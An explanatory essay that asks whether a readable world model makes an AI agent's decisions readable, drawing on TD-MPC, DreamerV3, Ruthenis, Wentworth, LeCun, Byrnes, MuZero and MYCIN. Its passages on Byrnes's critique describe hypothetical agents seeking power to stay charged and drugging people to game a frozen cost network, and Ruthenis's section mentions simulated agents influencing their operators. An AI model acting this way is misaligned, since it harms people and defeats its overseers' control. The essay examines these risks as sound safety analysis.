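# Whether a legible world model makes an agent's decisions legible

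## The parts of an agent and three senses of "legible"

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions, usually repeatedly, such as a program playing a video game, a robot arm, or a cart that carries parcels through a hospital. Some agents contain a world model, which predicts what follows from taking an action in a given state. Most world models are neural networks, whose internal numbers mean little to a reader. Engineers can also build a world model from named objects and a graph of what causes what, which a person can read.

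An agent's world model makes predictions, and other parts of the agent turn those predictions into actions. Even when the world model is readable, the other parts may be neural networks that nobody can read. Readable models appeal to people who worry about safety, who may hope that seeing what an agent predicts will let them know what it will do. People disagree about how much an inspector can learn about the whole agent from the readable part, and the disagreement is hard to follow without a clear picture of the parts.

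### How an agent chooses

The objective is the stated reward or cost that designers build or train the agent to optimise, for instance one point per parcel delivered minus ten per collision. Reward often comes long after the action that earned it, so many agents also have a value function, a learned estimate of the future reward to expect from a state. The planner is the procedure that uses the world model to compare possible action sequences. The policy is the mapping from what the agent observes to what it does. In an agent that plans, "policy" can mean the whole procedure or a smaller network inside it that suggests actions.

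*TD-MPC2* (2023) describes an agent for continuous control (tasks such as moving a robot's joints) that chooses its actions by planning. *Finetuning Offline World Models in the Real World* (2023), which uses the earlier version, TD-MPC, lists five learned components, which act in roughly this order. An encoder compresses the sensor readings into a short code. The policy network proposes action sequences, and the planner adds random variations. The dynamics model, which is the world model in the strict sense, predicts where each candidate sequence leads over the next few steps. A reward predictor scores each step, and the value function scores the final predicted state. The planner shifts its search toward the candidates with the best total scores, and the agent carries out the first action of the resulting plan, then plans again at the next step.

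For a rollout of three steps, the total for one candidate is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³V(s₃)

where r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the predicted rewards, s₃ is the state where prediction stops, V is the value function, and γ is a discount factor slightly below one that makes later reward count for less. The dynamics model supplies the states. It supplies none of the numbers that rank them. In the version of this loop that *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) takes as its baseline, V is the average of two estimates picked at random from a larger set, so the same plan can get a slightly different score on a second draw.

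Other agents act without a planner. DreamerV3, the agent in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), trains a policy network (the "actor") and a value network (the "critic") on 16-step trajectories that its world model generates. In use, the actor picks an action from the current state with no lookahead. Such a policy is called amortised because the work of comparing futures was done during training. The agent does not consult the model's predictions when it chooses, although the actor still receives the world model's summary of the present. Training relies heavily on the critic because DreamerV3's discount factor is 0.997. With a steady reward, about 95 percent of the discounted total lies beyond step 16, where the only estimate comes from the critic.

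Not every agent has every part. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) sorts current methods into those that learn a policy directly from demonstrations, with no explicit model of the environment, those that learn a world model for planning and control, and those that learn both together. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for studying the insides of world models. Every model used with the tool must have a predictive core, which encodes observations and advances the state, but the reward, actor and critic are optional. PlaNet, a planning agent, has a reward predictor but no actor, while DreamerV3 has all three optional parts. The paper's worked demonstration uses I-JEPA, an image model with no actions, rewards or values, so a researcher can evidently study a world model without studying any decisions.

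Papers do not always use separate terms for an agent's parts. *Finetuning Offline World Models in the Real World* uses "world model" for all five components together. In that sense, a legible world model would include a legible value function, which would resolve much of the dispute. The dispute remains if "world model" means only the part that makes predictions.

### What a structured world model adds

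In the agents above, a state is a string of unlabeled numbers. A structured world model instead holds explicit objects (a cart, a door), their properties (speed, open or shut) and a causal graph linking those properties. An arrow from one property to another means that changing the first would change the second. An inspector can follow the arrows to see, for example, what else would be different if the door were shut.

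Some recent systems partly achieve this. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) presents an agent called STICA, which splits each camera image into a few "slots", each a learned code meant to represent one object, and keeps a separate fixed code for the background. A Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, predicts the next state of every slot from the slots and past actions and rewards. Two more Transformers, one for the policy and one for the value function, learn from trajectories that the world model generates.

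STICA represents objects in slots, but the slots have no names, and a viewer has to decode one into a picture to see that it holds, say, a green button. STICA also has no graph of what causes what in the room. Nishimoto and Matsubara say they use "causality" to mean dependency between the network's input tokens, not causal inference. Their graph is a three-by-three table, fixed in advance, in which relevant objects influence the action or the value estimate and irrelevant objects do not. A small network scores how likely each slot is to be relevant. The table and the scores describe only what feeds into the decision.

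On eight tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated rooms with goals and obstacles, STICA earned an average return of 11.90, compared with 10.20 for DreamerV3, though DreamerV3 did clearly better on one of the simpler tasks. On two tasks, Nishimoto and Matsubara also tested the system's components separately. The object-based world model alone gave only a marginal gain over a comparable agent without one. Object-based policy and value networks helped noticeably, and the relevance scoring helped a lot. Although these results concern performance rather than legibility, they show that agents with the same world model design performed quite differently because their policy and value networks differed.

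Nishimoto and Matsubara also visualized the attention of the two networks. The value network concentrates on the target object, while the policy network also gives some weight to other objects. The visualizations show which objects feed into the value estimate, but not how the estimate would change if an obstacle moved closer. Safety Gym records a cost for failures alongside the reward, but Nishimoto and Matsubara scored only the reward, so their results don't show whether STICA is safe.

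### A robot and two corridors

Suppose a delivery robot has to carry a parcel to the far end of a building, and two corridors lead there. Its structured world model contains the robot, the parcel, the corridors and the people who walk in them. The model also includes the robot's speed and each corridor's length and level of foot traffic.

The causal graph is small and ends in two outcomes, delivery time and injury. The choice of route sets the distance and the foot traffic. Distance and speed set the delivery time. Foot traffic and speed set the chance of a collision, and a collision can cause an injury.

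The model predicts that route A will take 60 seconds with a 0.02 chance of injuring someone per trip, and that route B will take 90 seconds with a 0.001 chance. If all four numbers are correct, an inspector can trace each of them back to its causes and see that route A saves 30 seconds at twenty times the risk. The robot's choice also depends on how many seconds an injury is worth, which the graph doesn't include.

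### Inspectable, predictable, checkable

A system can be "legible" in at least three senses. A part is inspectable if a person can read it and say what each element stands for. An agent is predictable if a person, or a simple tool, can say in advance what it will do. It is checkable if someone can confirm or refute a claim about its behaviour, even if no one understands why it behaves that way.

Take the robot with the graph above and an unreadable neural network for everything else. Its world model is inspectable. The inspector cannot say which corridor the robot will take, and cannot confirm the claim that it always takes the safer one, because both depend on the network. (A much cruder claim does follow from the graph: with only these two routes, the chance of injury on a trip is at most 0.02 whatever the network does.)

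Suppose instead that a single opaque network drives the robot, with no graph. Its operators have logged 1,000 trips under ordinary conditions, and the robot took route B every time. They can predict the next trip with good confidence without understanding anything inside the network, but they can't conclude that the robot never takes route A. Even if the trips were independent and future trips resemble them, the record is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with the robot taking route A up to about 3 times in 1,000. That bound doesn't cover a fire drill, because a fire drill doesn't resemble the logged trips.

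People can sometimes check an agent that they can neither read nor predict, and researchers already do something close to this. They often train a neural policy and then copy it into a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in an action. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) observe in *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* that such copies allow verification but often have so many nodes that people struggle to understand them. Suppose the robot's driving policy is a tree with 50,000 endpoints, and the branches test unlabelled codes from a camera network. A short program can visit every endpoint and confirm that none sets a speed above one metre per second. But nobody can say what the codes stand for, or forecast the robot's path without running the whole tree on camera images that do not exist yet.

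The research literature already distinguishes legible models from legible decisions. *A survey on interpretable reinforcement learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2024) covers the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward. It divides the work on making these agents understandable into inputs, models and decision-making. Inputs are what the agent receives. Models cover transitions (what follows from an action) and preferences, usually as a reward function. Decision-making covers policies and value functions. The survey argues that all of these must be interpretable for the whole process to be interpretable. In one system it describes, a planner produces a readable high-level plan, and an unreadable low-level policy carries it out.

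Glanois and colleagues also borrow two finer terms. A model is decomposable if a person can understand each of its parts intuitively, and simulatable if a person could work through it by hand. Decomposable is close in meaning to inspectable. Simulatability is one route to prediction, though the example of the 1,000 logged trips shows that there are others. Simulatability depends heavily on size, so a very deep decision tree may lack it even though a neural network with a few hidden nodes may have it. Glanois and colleagues find little insight in applying these terms to a whole agent, so they grade each part separately. One agent might combine unreadable inputs with a simulatable reward and simulatable decisions.

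The survey places the reward function under models and the value function under decision-making, so an agent could have a fully legible model in the survey's sense, reward included, and a value function that nobody can read. Glanois and colleagues add that, for understanding why an agent selects an action, a legible account of its preferences matters at least as much as one of the environment's dynamics, and that researchers have studied it less. This is their judgement, not an experimental finding. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also treats the state space, the transition function and the reward function as separate things to make readable, and includes work that makes only the reward readable. The vocabulary remains unsettled, and Kohler and colleagues call the lack of definitions and of a common paradigm the field's biggest challenge.

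There are three main views on graphs like the robot's. The first is that a legible world model is most of what safety needs. The second is that decisions depend on the agent's values, planner and policy, so a person can read the model perfectly and still know little about the next action. The third is that the legible model should be used in a verifier, which doesn't require reading the agent. A verifier is a procedure that establishes whether an agent or its output meets a safety specification, a precise statement of which effects on the world are acceptable.

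Four questions help to decide between them. Do agents with correct models still make poor decisions, or decisions that nobody can explain? What can people learn about an agent's next actions from its explicit plans? Can people inspect a model with thousands of entities, rather than the handful in the robot's? Which parts of an agent must someone understand to support each safety claim? A safety claim here is a definite assertion about an agent's knowledge, behaviour or aims that its developers offer as a reason to deploy it.

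## The case that a legible world model is most of what safety needs

Thane Ruthenis, who works on the theory of agents, put the first view in its boldest form in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023), an essay on LessWrong, a forum where researchers debate AI safety. He asks readers to imagine tools that work only on the world model of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human or greater intellectual ability. People could use these tools to see everything the system knows, add or remove concepts, and run the world model to see what would follow from an imagined event. They could not read the system's plans, values or learned reactions. Ruthenis argues that the tools would still be enough for robust alignment, meaning an AI that reliably pursues what people intend.

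The tools in this thought experiment let people edit and run the world model as well as inspect it, but they reveal nothing about the parts that choose actions. If Ruthenis is right, people can make an AI safe without reading those parts.

### The pointers problem

His main reason is that an inspectable world model would solve what John Wentworth, another researcher on the theory of agents, calls the pointers problem. Designers can easily reward an AI for what sensors record, such as a smile on camera, but people mostly care about things no sensor records directly, such as whether the person smiling is happy.

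Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, works with a simplified human whose world model is a causal graph over variables X, and who picks the actions A that maximise

E[u(X) | do(A)]

This is the expected value of a utility function u if the person takes those actions. Most of the variables, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, are latent, which means the person infers them from sense data. The person cares about the facts and not just about their own estimates. For example, they want strangers to be happy, and tricking the person into believing that strangers are happy wouldn't help.

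An AI built to maximise u for this person therefore needs an account of what the person's variables correspond to, in the world or in the AI's own model. Sometimes they correspond to nothing, as when a person cares about the happiness of ghosts. A variable like "tree" looks more promising. It refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and even an observer with a very different world model could find that pattern, because examining one tree helps to predict others.

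Wentworth gives an example of what goes wrong without such an account. An AI shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and learns from their rankings. In one world, a genocide is happening in a place few people hear about. The person doesn't notice, and ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. They rank worlds low when the pictures include news footage of mass graves. The AI learns that mass killings should stay out of the news. Having the person rank the AI's actions directly would not fix this, because they would have to foresee everything each action leads to.

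Ruthenis argues that if people could read the AI's world model, they could define its objective in terms of what they care about. Without a readable model, the delivery robot's designers might penalise signals from a bump sensor, and the robot could then learn to hit people where the sensor doesn't reach. With the causal graph, they can penalise the injury variable itself.

But that solves only part of Wentworth's problem. The injury variable holds the robot's estimate of injury, while people care about actual injuries. A robot that searches for routes with low predicted injury will favour any route its model wrongly rates as safe. The model therefore has to be accurate as well as readable, particularly in the situations the search favours.

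### What people could do with the model alone

Ruthenis describes several ways to get from a readable world model to safety. Engineers could retrain the existing agent by finding a concept such as "faithful obedience" in the world model, building a reward from it, and fine-tuning the agent until it pursued that concept instead of some shallow correlate. However, the agent may already have aims of its own, and engineers can't read those aims to check whether the new training has replaced them. Engineers could also use the world model to find out what the agent knows without trusting its reports, which researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. Ruthenis thinks that solving this problem would be enough to make the rest of alignment solvable.

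Engineers could avoid those leftover aims by keeping only the world model and training a new policy on it, with a reward that refers to the model's concepts from the start. DreamerV3 trains policies in broadly this way, but the result is another unreadable network. People would know what they had trained it to do, but they would still have to find out whether it had learned that or something that only looked similar in training.

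Another possibility is to write the search procedure by hand. Ruthenis suspects that general-purpose search is fairly simple, and that most of the difficulty lies in the knowledge it draws on. Writing the procedure would give engineers more control than training a policy and let them build in precise safeguards. This is his strongest proposal for legibility, since the model, the objective and the planner would all be inspectable, but it depends heavily on search being simple. A hand-written search would have to look all the way ahead to the consequences that matter, or else use a learned value function, as TD-MPC2 does, which someone would then have to interpret.

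Finally, people could use the world model as an oracle without building an agent, and study it for insights into the rest of the alignment problem. The world model would stop improving, because it would have no policy to keep learning with. If the original agent had modelled itself, its world model might even contain a description of its own aims, which people could use to interpret the unreadable parts. Ruthenis advises against relying on such a description, because he expects a weaker system's picture of itself to be too inaccurate to help, and a system with an accurate picture to be dangerous to study.

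All of these proposals except the oracle need a target concept. Ruthenis doubts that "human values" is one definite thing, because people are too inconsistent. He has more hope for the process by which people work out their values, for corrigibility (roughly, a disposition to accept correction), and for "do what I mean", where the AI carries out an instruction as the speaker intended it. He is almost certain that the last is feasible. He reasons that anyone who could translate an alien world model into human concepts would probably have a mathematical account of such translation, and could program the AI to translate human instructions into its own concepts.

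### Why world models might be easier to read than values

All this assumes that people can read the world model of a very capable system. Ruthenis expects that to be hard, but easier than reading anything else that would suffice. One reason is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth discusses with Daniel Filan in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). Under this hypothesis, the world largely determines which high-level summaries are useful. A natural abstraction keeps the information about a system that is relevant far away from it, or that recurs across its parts, and drops the rest. Different learners should therefore arrive at similar concepts, including many that people already have.

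The other reason is that an agent's planner and its many learned habits all have to look things up in the world model, so the model has to store its concepts in a consistent and stable format. Once people had worked out that format, they could read the whole model at once instead of decoding it feature by feature. Ruthenis sees no such pressure on values or habits. Their inputs and outputs have to fit the rest of the system, but their internals can be messy. He places plans somewhere in between, because a planner has to be able to reread its own earlier plans, but different systems might write theirs in very different ways.

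Ruthenis acknowledges that the evidence from existing systems is mixed. He cites an experiment in which researchers edited a language model's stored facts so that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome. The model's answers about the tower then fitted its new location, but its answers about Rome didn't mention the tower. A system with a unified world model, which keeps all its knowledge of Rome in one place, would have connected the two. Ruthenis thinks that researchers have failed to spot the unified model or that one forms only in more capable systems, and that both are probably partly true. Either explanation could be true, but the experiment counts against his view until someone shows that one is.

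His arguments for readability also apply mainly to one part of a world model, its store of concepts. He is less sure about the simulation engine, which uses those concepts to work out what would happen, including the consequences of actions. An agent's habits may interfere with its simulations in opaque ways, as when someone imagines walking through a dark forest and fear changes what they expect to find there. An inspector who could read only the store would learn that the robot has concepts of corridors and injuries, but not necessarily what it expects to happen in corridor A.

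Several readers doubted that people would find the right concepts in a world model. One wrote that people can read a concept only if it has a natural abstraction, the AI learns that abstraction faithfully, and people can understand it. The commenter thought this reasonably likely for trees and dogs. Someone else was very optimistic about chairs and very pessimistic about human values. Another worry was that a world model can divide up the same facts in many ways, and that training affects which of those ways survive, so people can't count on finding a good target in an arbitrary AI. Ruthenis agreed that an AI would learn only the abstractions it had a use for. He granted that "human values" might be as muddled as this suggests, but expected his other targets to be more definite.

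A more hopeful commenter pointed out that even tiny language networks contain a clear signal for whether a text expresses happiness or unhappiness, and took this to be a measure of human values. But the signal tracks how people feel about a situation as they understand it. A similar measure misled the AI in Wentworth's example, where people ranked a world highly because they hadn't noticed the genocide.

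### Building an agent and reading one

Another commenter objected to the essay's central claim, arguing that an agent's ontology, the set of concepts it uses to describe the world, does not fully determine how it acts. Two agents could share an ontology and still behave very differently because they have very different purposes.

Ruthenis replied that he had never claimed otherwise. Knowing what a paperclip is doesn't turn a system into one that maximises paperclips. He proposed training a world model that contains the concepts people care about, reading it, and then using it as the foundation for a different agent whose goals refer to those concepts. The commenter still worried about schemes that look as if they would work but don't, given how much harm a mistake could do.

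The reply answers the objection but narrows the claim. Ruthenis is mostly defending the use of a legible world model to build a safe agent, rather than to read the decisions of an agent that already exists. Suppose an engineer throws away the delivery robot's opaque network, keeps the graph, and writes a rule: take the route with the lowest total of delivery time plus 3,000 seconds multiplied by the chance of injury. Route A scores 60 + 60 = 120, and route B scores 90 + 3 = 93. The robot takes route B, and anyone with the graph and the rule can work that out beforehand. An inspector assessing the original robot can't do the same calculation, because its network may not use any such figure for an injury.

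Training belongs partly to both uses. Engineers who fine-tune an old agent, or train a new policy on its world model, are building something, but someone still has to read or check the resulting agent's decisions. One of the essay's more sympathetic readers thought fine-tuning was much less promising than building a completely new policy whose only information about the world came from a model that people understood.

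### A world model with no agent

In *Research Agenda* (2025), the opening post of a series on "standalone world-models", Ruthenis judges that people are not on track to solve AGI alignment in time. He proposes building a powerful world model with no agent attached and using it to find methods for reading neural networks, enhancing adult intelligence or aligning later systems. The model would serve much the same purpose as the oracle in his earlier essay, but nobody would first have to create a dangerous agent and extract the model from it.

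The standalone model would consist of symbolic code. Ruthenis compares reading it to understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook. He hopes to produce it by compression, searching for the shortest program that reproduces a large and varied body of data. The search would measure length in a language people already know, such as Python. A short program avoids repetition, so it should define general concepts once and reuse them. Concepts foreign to people would need definitions in Python too, and the search would favour the shortest ones. A neural network would be a long definition, because each of its parameters adds to the length. Ruthenis therefore expects a chain of definitions in which every step is simple once the reader has understood the earlier ones.

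He divides the work into three problems. The first is how to learn an abstraction from many samples of its low-level parts, and he considers the theory for this well developed. The second is how to recognise a familiar abstraction in new data, as when the front page of a news site describes different events from one day to the next. He has a conceptual account of this but no formal one. The third is how to sort raw data into sets suited to learning abstractions, and he has only preliminary ideas about it. He estimated that the whole project would take three to five years, and offered between $5 and $100 for any flaw that changed his mind.

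Some replies questioned whether such a model could do without an agent. One commenter argued that there is no end of things to discover about wrinkled shirts, so something has to determine what is worth learning, and that only an agent that wants something can do that. Ruthenis answered that people could do this by choosing the training data and combining the finished model's concepts. In another reply, a commenter warned that a good model of the world has to model the agents in it, and that a simulated agent might try to influence whoever runs the simulation. Ruthenis counts this among the main failures to prevent, and suggests using data without agents in it, for instance by modelling only biology or physics. His critic doubted this would work, because agents are connected to almost everything people can observe.

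Other commenters questioned whether the plan was feasible. One who was familiar with program induction, the automatic discovery of programs from data, thought the plan needed a revolution in that field and asked what advantage Ruthenis had over the people already in it. Ruthenis promised to answer in private. Other readers doubted that a short Python program must be understandable, or that people can read even their own world models, since scientists struggle to explain their research taste. One of these readers guessed, with "huge uncertainty", that a readable model would be about as useful as an unreadable one four GPT generations older.

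In March 2026, Ruthenis's author page still described the agenda as his current work but listed no posts about it after September 2025. The agenda includes theoretical arguments that compression would produce readable code, but no experiment in which it has done so.

### LeCun's separate modules

A less demanding approach is to build an agent from separate parts with known jobs, even if most of them are neural networks. Yann LeCun sketched such a design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), which Ivan Vendrov summarises in *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* (2022). A learned world model predicts high-level features of the future instead of every pixel. The planner, which LeCun calls the actor, searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. An "intrinsic cost" module, which training cannot alter, scores how bad a state is, and a trainable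 critic estimates future intrinsic cost. The intrinsic cost is the agent's objective and the critic is its value function, though lower values are better for both. A configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

LeCun has kept to this general plan. In a Paris talk he gave while at Meta, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he described systems that learn world models from sensory input and plan actions to fulfil an objective. He called the approach Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI. By early 2026 he was executive chairman of AMI Labs, according to the biographical note in LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*.

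Vendrov argues that explicit planning makes such an agent much easier to inspect. Each action has a clear causal explanation: the world model predicted a low-cost result. If researchers could decode the world model's internal states, they could inspect each plan before the agent acted and stop any that led to a catastrophe. Decoding those states is a lot to assume, because LeCun's world model is learned and its states aren't labeled. Vendrov also expects the agent's safety to depend on interactions between the modules that nobody can predict in advance, so he puts more weight on testing than on design. On his account, people might be unable to predict the agent's behavior even if they could inspect every plan.

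Vendrov warns that if engineers train the modules together, the world model or the configurator could start to learn a policy of its own. Some of the agent's decisions would then come from a part whose label suggests that it only makes predictions.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks separating the world model from the critic is useful even if each consists of a trillion unreadable numbers. Engineers still know where each module is stored, what it does and how it gets updated, and can design interventions accordingly. He objects to what LeCun includes in the cost the agent minimises. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he notes that LeCun offers only brief suggestions, including hunger, pain, curiosity, and pleasure in human company and human joy. An agent that minimises "hunger" by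 keeping its battery charged has a reason to gain control over anyone who might not recharge it. Byrnes thinks many other motives, including useful ones, would give an agent similar reasons to seek power.

He has to guess at how LeCun would implement the kinder drives. People might rate video frames from one to ten on questions such as whether nearby humans are joyful or in pain. Engineers would train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, then freeze it inside the cost module. An agent could get an excellent score from this network by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin until they praised it. The network would have to score scenes quite unlike the ones people had rated, and the critic would have to score plans quite unlike anything the agent had tried. The search makes both kinds of error worse because it selects for low cost, and so tends to find plans whose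 cost the network or the critic has underestimated.

A commenter pointed out that LeCun's cost module seems to take its input from the world model's internal states, not from raw video. Byrnes granted that this might make the frozen network's errors less serious. But people would then have to rate states they couldn't read, and those states could change meaning as the world model kept learning while the cost module stayed fixed. A structured world model would help with the rating because people could attach a cost directly to a variable called "injury", though they would still have to make sure the variable kept meaning injury.

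The critic would remain a problem even with a well-chosen intrinsic cost, because it learns its estimates from experience rather than being given them by its designers. Byrnes suggests that if people could read the trained critic well enough, they could connect the designers' intentions directly to the agent's motivations, without needing a perfect intrinsic cost. This shortcut requires reading the agent's value function, which Ruthenis's thought experiment leaves opaque.

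## The case that decisions depend on values, planner and policy

Byrnes's shortcut goes through the critic because an agent stores its learned preferences there, and not in its world model. People who doubt that a legible world model makes decisions legible start from the same division of labour. Their argument is short:

1. A world model predicts what would follow from each action, and how likely each result is.
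2. To choose an action, an agent also needs a ranking of those results, and a procedure that settles which actions to compare and how far ahead to look.
3. The world model contains neither the ranking nor the procedure.
4. So two agents with the same world model can choose differently in the same situation, and nobody can tell from the model alone which of them will do what.

The third premise assumes the strict sense of "world model", the part that makes predictions.

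A model can still be very informative even if this conclusion holds. If one corridor were both faster and safer than the other, an inspector could predict the robot's route from the graph and the very weak assumption that the robot prefers less delay and fewer injuries. This is still an assumption about the robot's values, but few people would dispute it. The argument matters most when getting more of one good outcome means getting less of another, as it does in the robot's building.

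### The robot's missing number

Let w be the number of seconds the robot would spend to avoid one injury. With the graph's figures for the two corridors, a robot that minimises delivery time plus w times the chance of injury takes route A when

60 + 0.02w < 90 + 0.001w

which means when w is below about 1,579 seconds, or a little over 26 minutes.

A robot with w = 1,000 compares 80 with 91 and takes route A. A robot with w = 3,000, the figure in the engineer's hand-written rule, takes route B. Both robots have the same graph, and every number in it is correct. Over 10,000 trips, the first robot would injure about 200 people and the second about 10. An inspector who has read the graph knows both injury figures but not which one applies to the robot in the building.

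The graph narrows the question a good deal, because the inspector now needs to know only whether w is above or below 1,579. But this assumes that the robot adds up seconds and injuries in the way described. It might ignore any risk below 3 percent, or repeat whatever route it took yesterday. Either way, the graph would look the same, and there might be no w to find.

### Acting without the model

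An amortised policy can depart from the model even when an inspector knows the objective exactly. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, classes every version of Dreamer up to the fourth as "background planning", in which planning happens only during training. PlaNet, the system Dreamer grew out of, planned afresh at each step. Agents with much the same kind of world model can therefore differ in whether they consult its predictions before acting.

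The training procedure in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* shows how much besides the model shapes DreamerV3's actor. For each imagined step t, the agent computes a return

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ((1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁)

where rₜ is the predicted reward, cₜ marks whether the episode continues, vₜ is the critic's estimate, and λ is a weight between zero and one. The critic's opinion enters at every step as well as at the end of the trajectory. Training then makes an action more likely if its return beat the critic's estimate, and adds a small bonus for randomness. In use, the agent samples its action from the resulting probabilities, so even someone who could read the actor perfectly would often get only odds.

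If the delivery robot has a policy of this kind, correcting its graph may not correct its behaviour. Suppose w is 3,000 and the graph originally put the chance of injury on route A at 0.005. Route A's total was then 60 + 15 = 75, against 93 for route B, and training to minimise this total produced a policy that takes route A. Engineers then discover that the true chance is 0.02 and update the graph. A robot that planned each trip would switch to route B immediately, but the trained policy keeps taking route A until someone retrains it. An inspector who read the corrected graph and knew w would wrongly predict route B.

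### Values at the edge of the search

A robot that does plan has to stop looking ahead somewhere. MuZero, an agent that learned to play board games and video games, shows what happens at that point. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe how it builds a tree of possible continuations before each move, using 800 simulations in board games and 50 in video games. They train its value estimates toward the target

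zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₜ₊ₙ + γⁿνₜ₊ₙ

in which the u terms are the rewards over the next n steps and ν is an estimate, itself produced by a search, of everything after that. When MuZero plans, it scores a line of play on the same pattern, with predicted rewards along the way and the learned value function at the end.

If no reward falls within the n steps, every term but the last is zero and the score is γⁿν. The ranking of any two lines of equal length then depends entirely on the value function, though the model still determines which end states the agent compares. This is nearly always the case in board games, because MuZero receives +1 for a win or −1 for a loss only on the final move.

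Suppose the delivery robot looks ahead 10 seconds, and the people it might hit are all further along. Both routes have taken 10 seconds by then, so the robot chooses the one with the lower estimate of remaining time plus weighted risk. With w = 3,000, the correct figures are 110 for route A (50 seconds plus 60 for the risk) and 83 for route B. If the value function wrongly estimates 70 for route A, the robot takes route A, even though its graph contains the right chance of injury.

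Looking further ahead would help, because a planner that followed both corridors to the end would not need the value function. Its choice would depend only on the graph and w. But a robot that can speed up, slow down or hold steady once a second has more than 10⁴² possible action sequences over 90 seconds, too many to check them all.

MuZero's model isn't legible, because Schrittwieser and colleagues train its hidden states only to predict rewards, values and policies, without requiring them to match the true state of the game. But the argument about the end of the search also applies to its predecessor, AlphaZero, which searched with the exact rules of each game and still relied on learned values.

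### What the planner leaves out

No planner can try 10⁴² sequences, and in MuZero the policy network does much of the work of choosing which ones to try. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) explains that the network's action probabilities guide which actions the search simulates at each point in the tree. If the network gives an action a low probability, the search may never simulate it, in which case the agent never uses its model to predict what the action would lead to.

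Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero could learn a video game well with only six simulations per move during training, fewer than the number of available actions. Once fully trained, it also played video games well when it chose moves from the policy network alone. They suggest that the network had absorbed the benefits of search. An agent can therefore have a working planner that adds rather little to its decisions, in which case studying the planner would reveal little about how the agent makes them.

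A third route for the delivery robot, C, goes through a loading bay, takes 70 seconds and carries a 0.0005 chance of injury. Route C is the best choice for both robots, because its time in seconds plus w times its chance of injury is only 70.5 when w is 1,000 and 71.5 when w is 3,000. The graph includes route C, so an inspector who knew w would expect the robot to use it. But neither robot will use it if the network that proposes routes never proposes it.

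A planner can also skip parts of the model. Suppose an engineer saves computing time by having the planner calculate collision risks only when foot traffic is above a certain level. On quiet days, the planner just compares 60 seconds with 90 and takes route A, whatever w is. The arrows from speed and foot traffic to collisions are still in the graph and still correct, but on those days they don't affect what the robot does.

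### MYCIN's readable rules

People found a similar gap in MYCIN, a hand-coded medical program developed at Stanford in the 1970s to diagnose infections and recommend drugs. Its knowledge consisted of several hundred if-then rules that a doctor could read in English. Under one rule, if a patient has bacterial meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, and the patient is taking corticosteroids, then the cause may be *E. coli* (with a certainty of 0.4) or one of two other bacteria.

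William Clancey tried to use these rules to teach medical students through a tutoring program called GUIDON. His *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, reports that the rules left out most of what a student needed. When a user asked why MYCIN was requesting a piece of information, the program could print the rule that used the information and the goal that the rule served. It could not explain why the rule was true or why the program was pursuing that goal first.

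One of the two kinds of missing explanation was the justification for a rule. MYCIN had a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight, but the program didn't contain the reason, which is that the drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth. Someone who knows the reason also knows when to break the rule, for instance when an infection will kill the child and no other drug will work.

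The other was strategy. MYCIN established that a patient had meningitis before asking whether it was bacterial, because the rule writers had put the conditions in that order. The order amounted to a diagnostic plan, working from general categories of disease to specific ones, but nothing in the program marked it as a plan. MYCIN also tried the rules for each goal in numerical order, which reflected when people had typed them in, so it asked about alcoholism before steroids for no medical reason. Some conditions were not really medical either. The alcoholism rule first checked that the patient was over 17, mainly so that the program wouldn't ask about a child's drinking. A reader couldn't tell these cases apart, because they all looked like ordinary conditions in ordinary rules.

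Clancey also found that MYCIN's certainty numbers generally mixed probability with costs and benefits. A high number could mean that a disease was likely, or that missing it would be dangerous. Predictions and values can mix in the robot's graph too. Suppose a cautious engineer enters 0.04 instead of 0.02 as the chance of injury on route A. The robot with w = 1,000 now compares 100 for route A with 91 for route B, and takes route B. The graph now contains part of the engineer's attitude to injury, which an inspector would read as a fact about the corridor.

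Clancey's remedy was to write down the strategy too. Clancey (1986) describes a later program, NEOMYCIN, in which the procedure for diagnosis is written in its own well-structured language. The procedure includes general instructions, such as to consider unusual causes when there are any. Converting the old rules took many hours of consultation with the people who had written them.

MYCIN is an imperfect precedent because its rules mixed medical knowledge with instructions for using it, which a structured world model with a separate planner is meant to avoid. NEOMYCIN also suggests that people can make a strategy readable, at least when they wrote it and can still be asked what they meant. Nobody can be consulted in that way about a policy learned through training.

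In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) still stood by his earlier distinction between rules, strategy and justification, but he had changed his mind about what makes a system transparent. He now thought that a "glass box" design depends on how the design fits its users' practices and is not a property of the notation itself. On that view, a graph may be much easier to inspect for the engineers who drew it than for the hospital staff who share a corridor with the robot.

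### Inferring values from behaviour

If an inspector can't read w, they might try to infer it from the robot's choices. Suppose the robot takes route B in the original building. If it minimises time plus w times the chance of injury, w must be above 1,579. In another building, the figures are the same except that route B carries a 0.014 chance of injury. There the robot takes route A, so w must be below 5,000. Observations in more buildings would narrow the range further. This approach is called inverse reinforcement learning, and it looks for the reward function that explains observed behaviour.

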